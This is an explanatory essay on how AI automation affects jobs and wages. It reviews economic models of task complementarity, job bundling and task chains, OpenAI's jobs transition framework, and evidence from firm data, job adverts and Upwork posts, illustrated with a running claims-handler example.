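In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when the remaining tenth grows into a better job and when it is a smaller job for fewer people. If labour per unit falls to a tenth, the demand formula multiplies employment by 0.1^(1−ε), which means about a third of the jobs at ε = 0.5 and ten times as many at ε = 2. The outcome also depends on what people do with the time they save.

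Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study this with a model that the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993. Its name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, production takes several steps and a weak one lowers the value of all the others, so the qualities of the steps multiply. Gans and Goldfarb apply the idea to the tasks within a single job. A worker with H hours divides them among n tasks, and output is

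Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where qₛ = a × hₛ

Here qₛ is the quality of task s, hₛ the hours the worker gives it, and a the quality that an hour of work produces. Because the tasks are alike in every other respect, the worker does best by giving each one H ÷ n hours. The employer can rent a machine that performs a task at a fixed quality θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker spreads all H hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

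Y = θᵏ × (aH ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the claims handler's job consists of just four tasks of ten hours each, and ten hours of work on a task produces quality 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The insurer then automates document review and letters with software as good as the handler was, so θ = 1. The handler now has 20 hours each for phone calls and disputed claims, which raises the quality of both to 2, and output becomes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the software were half as good as the handler, output would stay at 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. Gans and Goldfarb call this effect of shifting time to the remaining tasks the focus mechanism.

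| Tasks automated | Output if θ = 0.5 | if θ = 1 | if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Two | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Three | 0.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| All four, with no handler | 0.06 | 1 | 5.1 |

This job's exposure score is 50% once AI can do two of its tasks. Reading that score as the share of work lost assumes that the tasks are separate, so that hours freed from paperwork do not improve the rest of the job. In the O-ring model, the handler uses those hours to do the phone calls and decisions better, and losing a handler then reduces output more than before. Pay can therefore rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up task-level risk linearly will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one task better makes the others more valuable.

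That conclusion depends on demand, as Imas points out. Suppose customers treat better work as a substitute for more work, so that one worker who produces 4 replaces four who produced 1. Each worker's output has then quadrupled, whereas halving the labour would only double it. At ε = 0.5, quadrupling leaves 50 of every 100 workers, compared with 71 for doubling. The focus mechanism makes job losses worse here because it makes each person more productive. In claims handling, quality cannot replace quantity so easily, since every claim needs a decision. Whether the insurer keeps all 100 handlers then depends on whether better decisions, with fewer wrongful payments and lawsuits, are worth more to it than the salaries it could save.

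The size of the gain also depends on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, which is rarely true of a phone call. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating two of the four tasks would double output instead of quadrupling it. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason for smaller gains, which is that doing one task can make a person better at related ones. For example, a handler who stops reading the files may well become worse at judging disputed claims. Workers may therefore keep doing some work that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a group has little or no effect on output.

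Complementary tasks also make adoption uneven. Suppose that each machine costs 1.5 units of output to rent and that software cannot yet do the handler's whole job. With θ = 0.98, the insurer is left with 0.82 after rent if it uses one machine and 0.84 if it uses two, so it is better off with the handler alone, who produces 1. With θ = 1.02, one machine leaves 0.92 and two leave 1.16. A small improvement in the software therefore takes the insurer from automating no tasks to automating two. A forecaster who concluded from years without automation that the job was safe could soon be wrong.

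Workers can also use freed time in ways that employment and wage records miss. Gans describes a software engineer who uses the hours saved on documentation and routine debugging to refine a favourite tool. Pay, contracted hours and headcount stay the same, but the job is quite different. AI may instead lengthen the working week, as suggested by some research Gans cites on exposure and the working day. In that case, T rises in the formula and handling the same claims takes fewer people.

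### When AI can do the last task

In the table above, with θ = 1, output falls from 4 to 1 when the insurer automates the last of the four tasks. Once the other three are automated, the handler spends all 40 hours on that task and does it at quality 4, while the software does it at quality 1. Before any automation, software of quality 1 would have matched the handler on that task. In this model, partial automation raises the quality software needs to match the handler on the last task, in proportion to the number of tasks the job began with. An insurer might still replace the handler before software reaches that quality if the salary is larger than the value of the lost output.

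Once software meets that standard, the worker's contribution drops from its highest level to zero. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same reversal in complex tasks. While some steps resist automation, demand for human work in those steps rises, but it falls once automation is complete. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict as soon as full automation is credible. The worker may be more valuable than ever, but the employer also has a better alternative to hiring them.

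Imas therefore worries more about some jobs with modest exposure scores than about some with high ones. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living, and a long-haul driver's job is mostly to move the truck safely, since other people usually do the loading and plan the logistics. Companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on limited routes. A management consultant has a higher exposure score, but the job combines seven or eight tasks, and automating a few of them leaves the consultant more time for clients.

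A reader who commented on Imas's essay noted that jobs with complementary tasks might become steadily more valuable and then disappear abruptly, while jobs with separable tasks would shrink at a foreseeable pace. Data from the years of partial automation could then show that exposed workers earn more, and an estimate of the link between exposure and employment based on those data would have the wrong sign for what happens when AI takes the last task.

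### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Two jobs can have the same average exposure to AI but leave their workers very different scope to use the time it frees. Suppose a chatbot improves each of one job's four tasks by 10%, while an expenses system improves one of another job's four tasks by 40% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average improvement is 10% in both, but in the second job the worker can shift effort to the three unaffected tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measure average exposure and its concentration separately. Their model predicts that employment falls as average exposure rises but, for a given average, is higher when that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

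They tested this on publicly traded companies between 2014 and 2023, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts. Their measure of exposure varies between employers, unlike scores that are the same for every claims handler in the country. They first found employees whose job is to build or adapt AI for their company, then used an LLM to extract over a million distinct uses of AI from those employees' own job descriptions. A second language model converted each use, and each task in O\*NET, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A task counted as exposed to a use if the two were among the 5% most similar pairs.

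AI replaced labour at the level of tasks. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, job adverts mentioned the related skills about 2% less over the next five years. Adverts for claims adjusters, for example, put much less weight on skills linked to document review and claims investigation.

AI's effect on jobs is harder to measure than its effect on tasks because the reasons companies adopt AI can also affect employment. Large, profitable firms adopt more AI and also tend to grow more slowly, and a firm may use AI for jobs it cannot fill. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each company's AI adoption from the universities it recruited from between 2005 and 2009. Companies found it easier to hire AI specialists later if those universities happened to produce many of them. State Street and BNY Mellon, for example, do similar business, but State Street hired mainly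 from New England and BNY Mellon mainly from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. The researchers estimated how exposed each company's occupations were to AI from what all other companies did with it, then compared occupations over five years.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in employment, simple comparison | Change in employment, using university ties |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of the occupation at the firm | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
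| Concentration of that exposure in a few tasks | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| AI adoption by the firm as a whole | +10% to +11% | almost +20% |

The signs are the same in both columns and agree with the model. The sizes are less certain, particularly for concentration, where the second method gives an effect about five times as large. Hampole and colleagues attribute most of that gap to measurement error, which pushes simple estimates towards zero. The results weakened only slightly when they dropped the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 companies that employed the most, and the whole high-tech sector.

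The three effects almost cancel out at most pay levels. The best-paid occupations were among the most exposed, and average exposure alone would have cut their share of employment by about 7% over five years. But their exposure was also concentrated, and people in them worked at companies that grew, so their share rose by about 3%. Among the broad groups, food preparation and serving fell the most, by 4.6%. An exposure score would have placed these workers among the safest in the economy, because AI did little of their work. But the restaurants and caterers that employ them rarely adopted AI, and grew more slowly than companies that did.

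Legal occupations, by contrast, grew by 7.6%, partly because the AI of those years did little legal work. LLMs handle legal text well, so that growth is a poor predictor of the next decade. The study ends in 2023 and covers very little generative AI, though Hampole and colleagues expect the same three forces to apply to it. The study also excludes computer occupations, because many of those workers install and maintain the AI.

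The study's comparisons are also relative, so they show which jobs gained on others but cannot show whether AI raised or lowered employment in the whole economy. If adopting companies grew by taking customers from companies without AI, the almost 20% in the table is partly a transfer of jobs between employers. One insurer's elasticity differs from the market's for the same reason. The study is good evidence against inferring job losses directly from average exposure, but much weaker evidence that total employment holds up.

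### Which tasks remain, and who can do them

AI also changes who is qualified for a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, begin with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks were left mostly with problems that require specialised knowledge, and inventory clerks mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. A forecast based on exposure would treat the two jobs alike.

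| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by assuming that everyone in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks, and that a worker can do any task up to a certain level of expertise but none above it. Automating the simple tasks raises the average expertise of the remaining ones, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks lets less qualified people do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. A forecaster who treats falling employment and falling pay as signs of the same decline will therefore misread both occupations.

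To test this on 303 occupations, they compared official task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They measured the expertise in a task by its vocabulary, treating words that are rare in ordinary English and appear mostly in one field as signs of specialised knowledge. Relative pay fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones, while the opposite happened in occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones.

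The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and those that lost tasks tended to shrink, as an exposure forecast would predict. But a change in who is able to do the work can outweigh this effect.

The accounting clerks' case has other possible explanations. The model assumes that the elasticity of demand is above one, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment might have fallen because demand for the clerks' output was saturated. Average pay could also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left. Comparing one pair of occupations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the pattern across all 303 occupations is better evidence for the role of expertise.

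The effect on the claims handler's job depends on which eight-hour task the AI takes. If it writes the letters, the handler spends more of the week on disputed claims, which need experience, so the insurer has fewer suitable applicants. If it decides the disputed claims instead, many more people can do the job. Each task takes up a fifth of the week, so the exposure score by hours is the same in both cases.

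Generative AI can also lower the barrier to an occupation without taking over any tasks, by guiding less qualified people through them. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, give the example of nurse practitioners who use such guidance for parts of a diagnosis that once required a physician. They had LLMs rate the expertise each O\*NET task demands with and without AI help, then used the ratings to calculate how many more workers would qualify for each occupation. Occupations with nearly identical exposure scores differed substantially on this measure.

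The number of newly qualified workers tends to rise with the expertise an occupation requires, then drops sharply at the very top, where few people are close enough to the threshold to qualify when it falls. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, higher productivity raises pay in an occupation and a larger pool of qualified workers lowers it. Across the economy, higher productivity widens pay gaps between occupations more than the larger pools narrow them, so inequality rises. These projections rely on LLM ratings that Hosseini and Lichtinger say are hard to validate. They also leave out how fast firms adopt AI and how firms might change the jobs themselves.

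Some early evidence fits the idea. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job adverts in 39 countries, which found that advertised pay rose after ChatGPT's release in jobs where automation raised the expertise required, but not in jobs where automation lowered it.

### OpenAI's framework

Richmond (2026) tries to add some of these conditions to an exposure score. *The AI jobs transition framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, sorts 921 American occupations by three measures. The first is exposure, taken from the 2023 scores. The second is "human necessity", meaning whether the law, the need for a relationship or the physical nature of the work keeps a person in the job. Court reporters, for example, are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript. The third is the elasticity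 of demand.

The measures lead to four groups, whose shares of employment are as follows:

- Jobs with less immediate change (46%), mostly because AI can do too little of the work.
- Jobs that grow with AI (12%), where exposure is high and lower costs should bring enough new demand.
- Jobs that will reorganise (24%), where exposure is high and demand will not keep up, but the work still needs a person. Employment may fall.
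- Jobs at high automation risk (18%), where exposure is high, demand will not keep up and little requires a person.

Richmond estimated the elasticities by giving GPT-5.4 a description of each occupation and asking how much more of its output people would want over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Richmond then used the answers to weigh the labour saved by a 10% rise in productivity against the extra output, as in the claims handler formula. The question about demand makes sense for a lawyer's advice but is harder to interpret for claims handling, which customers do not buy separately.

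Richmond calls the elasticities the least directly observed part of the framework and reports that they largely agree with published estimates. The agreement is loose for teachers, where the LLM's answers range from 0.3 to 0.45 and the published figure Richmond cites, for Wisconsin, is 0.72. With the 30% saving used earlier, elasticities of 0.3 to 0.45 imply losing 18% to 22% of teachers, and 0.72 implies losing about 10%. The Wisconsin figure comes from the market for teachers, not from the price of schooling, so it may not measure quite the same thing as the LLM's answers, which leaves little to check them against.

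OpenAI's own accounts also differ on which group some occupations belong to. Richmond lists software developers among those with the most elastic demand, and Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reports that the study puts software engineering among the jobs that could grow. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary from the same month, instead puts software developers among the jobs that will reorganise, where employment may decline. Teachers are in the group with less immediate change in Morningstar's account but in the reorganising group in OpenAI's summary. A student deciding whether to study programming could get conflicting advice from these descriptions of the same framework.

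Richmond checks the groups against records of work-related ChatGPT use. This use covers an estimated 23.8% of working time in the jobs at high automation risk, 22.7% in the jobs that should grow with AI, and 6.4% in those with less immediate change. Usage therefore separates exposed jobs from unexposed ones, as the exposure score already did, but not the exposed jobs that should shrink from those that should grow. The framework depends on the LLM's elasticities for that distinction.

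Unemployment figures don't distinguish the three exposed groups either. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of them, including the one that should grow, and by 0.6 points among jobs with less immediate change. Richmond says the groups show where pressure may appear first and are not forecasts of job losses, and OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* repeats this warning. If so, two years of unemployment data cannot refute the framework, though they don't support it. The data also leave out graduates who have never found a first job, among whom pressure might appear early, because Richmond assigns unemployed people to groups by their most recent occupation.

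## How firms redraw jobs around AI

OpenAI's framework and most exposure scores rely on O\*NET's descriptions of occupations. But an insurer that buys AI software can also change what its claims handlers do, and O\*NET may take years to record the change. O\*NET resurveys occupations on a rolling five-year cycle, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, and an occupation's task profile stays the same between surveys. If O\*NET last surveyed an occupation in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, forecasters could still be scoring the old job in 2027.

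### Why one person does several tasks

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a professor wiping the board to explain why jobs include tasks that waste the worker's skills. The university pays a professor's rate for work that needs almost no skill, but giving the chore to someone cheaper would mean finding that person in the middle of a lecture, explaining what to do and waiting, which would take more time than it saved. Employers therefore weigh the savings from specialisation against the time people spend handing work to one another. Hand-offs take little time at some points, such as when a design is finished, but longer partway through a task, when the next person has to work out what the last one was doing.

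A job bundle is the set of tasks that make up one job. The bundle is weak if an employer can split tasks off cheaply and strong if it cannot. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano describes what makes a bundle strong. One factor is unpredictable demand, since a routine customer call about a bug can reveal a much worse problem with the account, and moving the customer between a machine and a person is costly. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years, and a senior manager there gave this as the reason for not separating routine work from delicate work. A bundle is also stronger when doing one task helps a worker learn another, as when reading files teaches a claims handler to judge disputed claims. Accountability is another factor, because clients and regulators want a person they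 can hold responsible, and if AI drafts a letter rejecting a claim and a handler signs it, it is hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.

### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano and colleagues model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can use AI to assist a worker who still does both, or let AI do its task alone and employ a person only for the other.

Suppose the insurer's software could handle all the paperwork by itself. Documents and letters take 24 of the claims handler's 40 hours, or 12 if the AI only assists, which gives the 28-hour total used in the earlier forecast. If the software does all the paperwork, the handler still spends 16 hours on phone calls and disputed claims, plus the time needed to find out what is in files that no person has read. If that takes 3 hours, the total is 19 and the insurer does better to separate the paperwork from the job,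 so the bundle is weak. If it takes 14 hours, the total is 30 and the insurer does better to keep the AI as an assistant, so the bundle is strong. The tasks, the software and the exposure score are the same in both cases.

A job therefore narrows when the firm loses little by separating its tasks. In the model, narrowing displaces workers only if demand for the product is inelastic enough. Under the simplest conditions used earlier, where wages are the only cost and software is free, the insurer keeps 69 of its 100 handlers at a demand elasticity of 0.5 if it separates the paperwork, and 84 if AI only assists. At an elasticity of 2, it needs 211 handlers after separation and 143 with assistance. Separation makes the change in employment larger, whether that change is a loss or a gain. When the bundle is strong, the worker still sells the whole service and, in the model, keeps a larger share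 of what customers pay for it.

Garicano's main historical case is travel agents. Employment at American travel agencies is more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years, because customers could easily book flights and hotels without an agent. The agents who stayed moved towards planning and luxury travel. Average weekly earnings at agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Part of that rise may come from the worst-paid agents leaving, but it fits the idea that the internet took over the weak part of the job and left agents the strong part.

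Cases like this one are limited as evidence because a bundle is easy to call strong once the job has survived. A forecaster needs to measure beforehand how much would be lost by splitting up the tasks. Garicano's traits suggest what to look for, such as how often a routine request turns into a difficult one, but O\*NET's task lists don't contain that information.

### One broad role or two specialist ones

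Suppose the claims handler's bundle is weak and the AI takes over the paperwork. The insurer still has to decide whether to have one person handle both the phone calls and the disputed claims or create a specialist role for each. Gans studies this choice in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, which has two versions with different models.

In the May 2026 version, workers have different strengths, and how a firm combines the remaining tasks into jobs determines which skills it pays for. For example, one handler's work might be worth $32 an hour on the phone and $24 on disputed claims, while a colleague's is worth $24 on the phone and $32 on disputed claims. If both split their time equally between the two tasks, each one's work is worth an average of $28 an hour, compared with $32 if each specialises in their stronger task.

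Suppose AI also lowers the value of every handler's hour by $2, perhaps because customers settle the simplest claims themselves. The two specialists earn $30, $2 more than before. A researcher who compares them with workers in an unexposed job and assumes the handlers' job has not changed will conclude that exposure to AI raises pay. At an insurer that kept the broad role, the same AI lowers pay to $26. This produces the sign error in wage regressions described earlier. The researcher can correct it only by finding out how firms divided the work after they adopted AI.

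A broad role can also include work from outside the old job. In an essay on the same subject, Gans considers an employer that expands the surviving role to include monitoring the AI system, which separate technical staff used to do. A skill that previously had no effect on claims handlers' pay would then become important to it.

In the later version of the paper, Gans ranks tasks by the expertise they require, and the most expert task in a job sets its wage. Autor and Thompson use a similar rule, but in Gans's model employers choose which tasks go together. Adding easier tasks to a job takes up time paid at the expert's wage, while giving them to someone else means whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what happened before.

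Suppose deciding disputed claims pays $40 an hour and work that involves only phone calls pays $24. With the paperwork gone, the claims that the original 100 handlers worked on take 800 hours of calls and 800 hours of decisions a week. If the insurer splits the role, the people who decide claims have to catch up on what claimants said by phone. The table shows the result for different amounts of catch-up time per eight hours of decisions.

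| Arrangement | People on $24 | People on $40 | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad role | 0 | 40 | $64,000 |
| Two roles, no catching up | 20 | 20 | $51,200 |
| Two roles, 2 hours of catching up | 20 | 25 | $59,200 |
| Two roles, 4 hours of catching up | 20 | 30 | $67,200 |

The insurer prefers the broad role when catching up takes more than 3.2 hours. When it takes less, the insurer splits the job, employing more people than it would in the broad role but paying many of them much less, so a forecast can be right about headcount and wrong about pay. In one version of Gans's model, the specialists have different talents and both gain from the split, but in the other, the tasks differ only in how much expertise they take and the caller loses.

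According to the later version, automation splits a job when the machine has a standardised interface that anyone can operate. If operating the machine requires context that the worker already has, the job tends to widen, provided that it is not the most expert job and the number of jobs stays the same. AI can also redraw jobs without automating any of their tasks. If software summarised phone calls so well that catching up took 2 hours instead of 4, the insurer in the table would move from one role to two. Catching up may not appear on a task list, so an exposure score could easily miss this.

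Gans also finds that gradual improvements in technology can shift a noticeable amount of work between jobs even though the shift itself saves employers very little. The savings are small because moving a job's boundary slightly in either direction barely changes the cost near the cheapest arrangement. An analyst who waits for a jump in productivity before checking whether jobs have changed could therefore miss the change. Standardised interfaces, by contrast, can cause sudden reorganisation.

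A strong bundle may protect one worker and harm another. An insurer might employ juniors to read files and seniors to decide disputes. If it gives file-reading software to the seniors, who need to know the files anyway, the senior job survives and the junior one disappears. A forecast that treated the two jobs as separate lists of tasks would miss that the seniors had taken over the juniors' work.

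### Chains of steps

The order of the work matters too. Demirer and colleagues divide production into a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, the person checks only the result of the last step.

AI sometimes fails, and the worker then has to ask for another attempt and check again. If checking one attempt takes time t, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time for the chain is

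t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain of AI steps fails more often but doesn't need more checks per attempt. One example has three consecutive steps. The last column of the table divides each step's checking time by its chance of success, which gives the expected checking time if AI did that step separately.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
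|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides step by step, a person does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 35.4. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The firm then gives AI even step 2, which AI fails 70% of the time, because handing that step to a person would break the chain and require another check.

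Under the 2023 exposure rubric, all three steps in this example would count as unexposed, because AI doesn't halve the time for any step on its own. Yet the chain cuts the total time from 39 to 15.6, a saving of 60%. That saving depends on errors in the earlier steps showing up when the last one is checked. This may not happen in claims handling, where a well-written letter can rest on a misread document.

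Because of chains, the time AI saves also depends on how the exposed steps are arranged, even when their share of the workflow stays the same. In another example, AI does two of a workflow's four steps fairly well and the other two badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2.

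To test this idea, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order in which people perform tasks, which O\*NET does not record. They used practitioners' step-by-step descriptions of business processes and had an LLM put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in order. They combined these sequences with the 2023 exposure ratings and Anthropic's usage data. The steps AI performs occur in unbroken runs more often than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI does fewer steps when the exposed ones are scattered. These are correlations, and people who use a chatbot for one writing task may use it for the next out of habit. Comparing similar steps across workflows rules out some explanations of this kind, but not all.

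So far, jobs and wages have been fixed, as they are in the model's short run. In the long run, the firm can also redraw the jobs, and the hourly wage for each one is the sum of the skills its tasks require, because the worker has to learn all of them. The employer pays that wage for every hour. The cost of a job is therefore

(total skill) × (total time + hand-off time)

An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues gives an example with two steps. One step needs skill 2 and takes 4 hours, and the other needs skill 4 and takes 2 hours. A hand-off between two workers takes the first worker 5 hours. With AI, each step needs skill 2 and takes 2 hours. The last row of the table adds a case in which AI also makes hand-offs quicker.

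| Situation | Cost as one job | Cost as two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 × 6 = 36 | 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26 |
| With AI, hand-off takes 5 hours | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × (2 + 5) + 2 × 2 = 18 |
| With AI, hand-off takes 3 hours | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × (2 + 3) + 2 × 2 = 14 |

AI leads the firm to merge the two jobs unless it also makes hand-offs easy. The merged job pays 4, the same as the better-paid worker earned before, and the job that paid 2 is gone. The earlier version of the paper suggested that AI might generally reduce specialisation. The October 2026 version makes no prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower, and instead describes the measurements needed to find out.

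Scores based on time can also miss long-run job losses. In another example from the earlier version, a task takes 5 hours and needs skill 5, so it costs 25. With AI it takes 8 hours, because the AI usually fails, but the person checking needs only skill 1, so the cost falls to 8. The rubric would class the task as unexposed because AI makes it slower, but the firm adopts AI and the skilled worker loses the job.

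The model leaves out some things that matter for forecasts, notably new steps, because its list of steps is fixed. It also assumes that the skills for different steps don't overlap, which exaggerates the savings from specialising. Demirer and colleagues say it would be enough to assume that each additional step requires at least some additional skill.

### What employers ask for in job adverts

If employers are redrawing jobs, their adverts should show it. Fangyan Wang, Zaiyan Wei and Yang Wang of Purdue University test this in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (May 2026). They started with more than 188 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. They grouped the adverts by occupation, industry and seniority, then randomly sampled 5% of each group in each half-year, for a total of 9.37 million.

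They then gave each advert an exposure score. One LLM extracted three to ten tasks from the text, and another rated each task as E0, E1 or E2, following the 2023 rubric. Tasks linked to specialised skills counted twice as much as those linked to general skills, and E2 tasks had the usual half weight. The scores averaged by occupation agree closely with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but scores can also differ between adverts for the same occupation and change over time. Since the same models rated adverts from every year, a change in the average comes from what employers wrote, not from improvements in AI.

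Average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. Employers can lower the average by advertising fewer exposed jobs and more of the others (hiring reallocation) or by advertising the same jobs with less-exposed tasks (job redesign).

An invented labour market with only two types of job shows how to separate these effects. Claims handlers work at a desk, and damage inspectors visit flooded houses.

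| Job | Share of adverts, 2021 | Share of adverts, later | Exposure, 2021 | Exposure, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 60% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Damage inspector | 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average exposure | | | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The average falls by 0.09. The method that Wang, Wei and Wang use, a version of one that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, divides the fall into three parts:

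- Hiring reallocation. Use the later shares of adverts but keep exposure as it was in 2021. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, a fall of 0.04.
- Job redesign. Keep the 2021 shares but use the later exposure. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, a fall of 0.06.
- Interaction. The two falls add up to 0.10, which is 0.01 too much. The reallocation step treated each lost handler advert as having an exposure of 0.6, but by then handlers' exposure was only 0.5. The interaction corrects for this by adding 0.01 back.

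In general, with w for a job type's share of adverts, E for its exposure and Δ for the change since 2021, the change in average exposure is

Σ(Δw × E₂₀₂₁) + Σ(w₂₀₂₁ × ΔE) + Σ(Δw × ΔE)

To express the parts as percentages, the researchers ignore their signs. In the example, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.01 add up to 0.11, so reallocation accounts for 36%, redesign for 55% and the interaction for 9%. These are shares of the total movement, including changes that cancel out, not of the net fall of 0.09.

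In the real data, the researchers added up the parts in the same way for every quarter from the third quarter of 2023, when average exposure fell clearly below its 2021 level, to the second quarter of 2025. They defined job types as combinations of occupation, industry and seniority.

| Adverts | Average exposure, whole period | Hiring reallocation | Job redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
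| All | 0.396 | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 0.426 | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 0.381 | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 0.582 | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

A forecaster with a fixed score for each occupation could at best have seen the reallocation.

Redesign was less important for both junior and senior jobs than for the intermediate group. That group includes every advert with no clear sign of seniority in its text, which is 87% of the sample, so its results unsurprisingly resemble the total. For senior jobs, employers mostly changed which positions they advertised. For junior jobs, the large interaction arises mainly because adverts increased in some job types where exposure was falling and decreased in others where it was rising. An entry-level job's exposure score from before these changes would be a poor guide to what a graduate would find there now.

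The changes are small. Average exposure fell by less than 4%, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. In the first quarter of 2022, before the release, it was 0.017 above its 2021 level, almost as large a change as the 0.020 fall by the second quarter of 2025. Ordinary changes in hiring can evidently move the average about as much as the decline the researchers set out to explain. On this point, the evidence for redesign is better than the evidence for reallocation, because the redesign part stayed close to zero until the middle of 2023 and then became steadily more important.

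Reallocation also has causes other than AI. Many jobs exposed to AI are in finance, information and professional services, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates, and rates rose steeply in 2022. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis within each sector, so that a general slump in finance could not affect the result. Reallocation became somewhat smaller, and redesign hardly changed. This does not rule out causes that affect some jobs in a sector more than others. For senior jobs, reallocation turned negative in the second quarter of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Remote jobs, which are much more exposed to AI on average than other jobs, fell from 6.1% of adverts to 5.1%, but employers had reasons other than AI for calling people back to the office.

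The redesign figure is also limited because it relies on adverts, which describe what an employer says it wants from a new recruit, while existing staff may be doing something else. Adverts might also change because employers have started writing them with chatbots, or because a different mix of companies is hiring within the same job type. The study doesn't observe which employers use AI. If one insurer gave its document review to software and another sent it to a contractor abroad, their adverts could change in the same way. Wang, Wei and Wang note that the decline began at about the time business versions of chatbots appeared, but they do not claim that AI caused it. The 52% and 39.5% describe how the content of adverts changed and cannot establish how much of the change is due to AI.

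### Freelance projects and the British civil service

Freelance marketplaces should show job redesign sooner than ordinary employment, since a client can request a new combination of tasks without reorganising a department. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) sorted the work requested in job posts on Upwork, a large freelance platform, into more than 400 standard tasks and looked at which ones clients combined in a single project. The team came from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject.

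Projects that involved AI contained only slightly more tasks than others, but they more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, even when the number of tasks was similar. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. This is more direct evidence of new bundles than the adverts provide, though some combinations could be new simply because they include a task that hardly existed before, such as editing AI-generated video. The higher budgets may also reflect the kind of client that asks for AI work.

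Chin and colleagues compared Upwork categories with what people use ChatGPT for. In 43 of 63 categories, the work either was common on ChatGPT and lost share of Upwork posts, or was uncommon and gained share. Posts for content writing, which clients can easily separate from the rest of a project, fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between 2023 and 2025. Of the other 20 categories, 14 lost share although people used ChatGPT for them relatively little. It is not possible to tell from the data whether any particular client replaced a freelancer with a chatbot.

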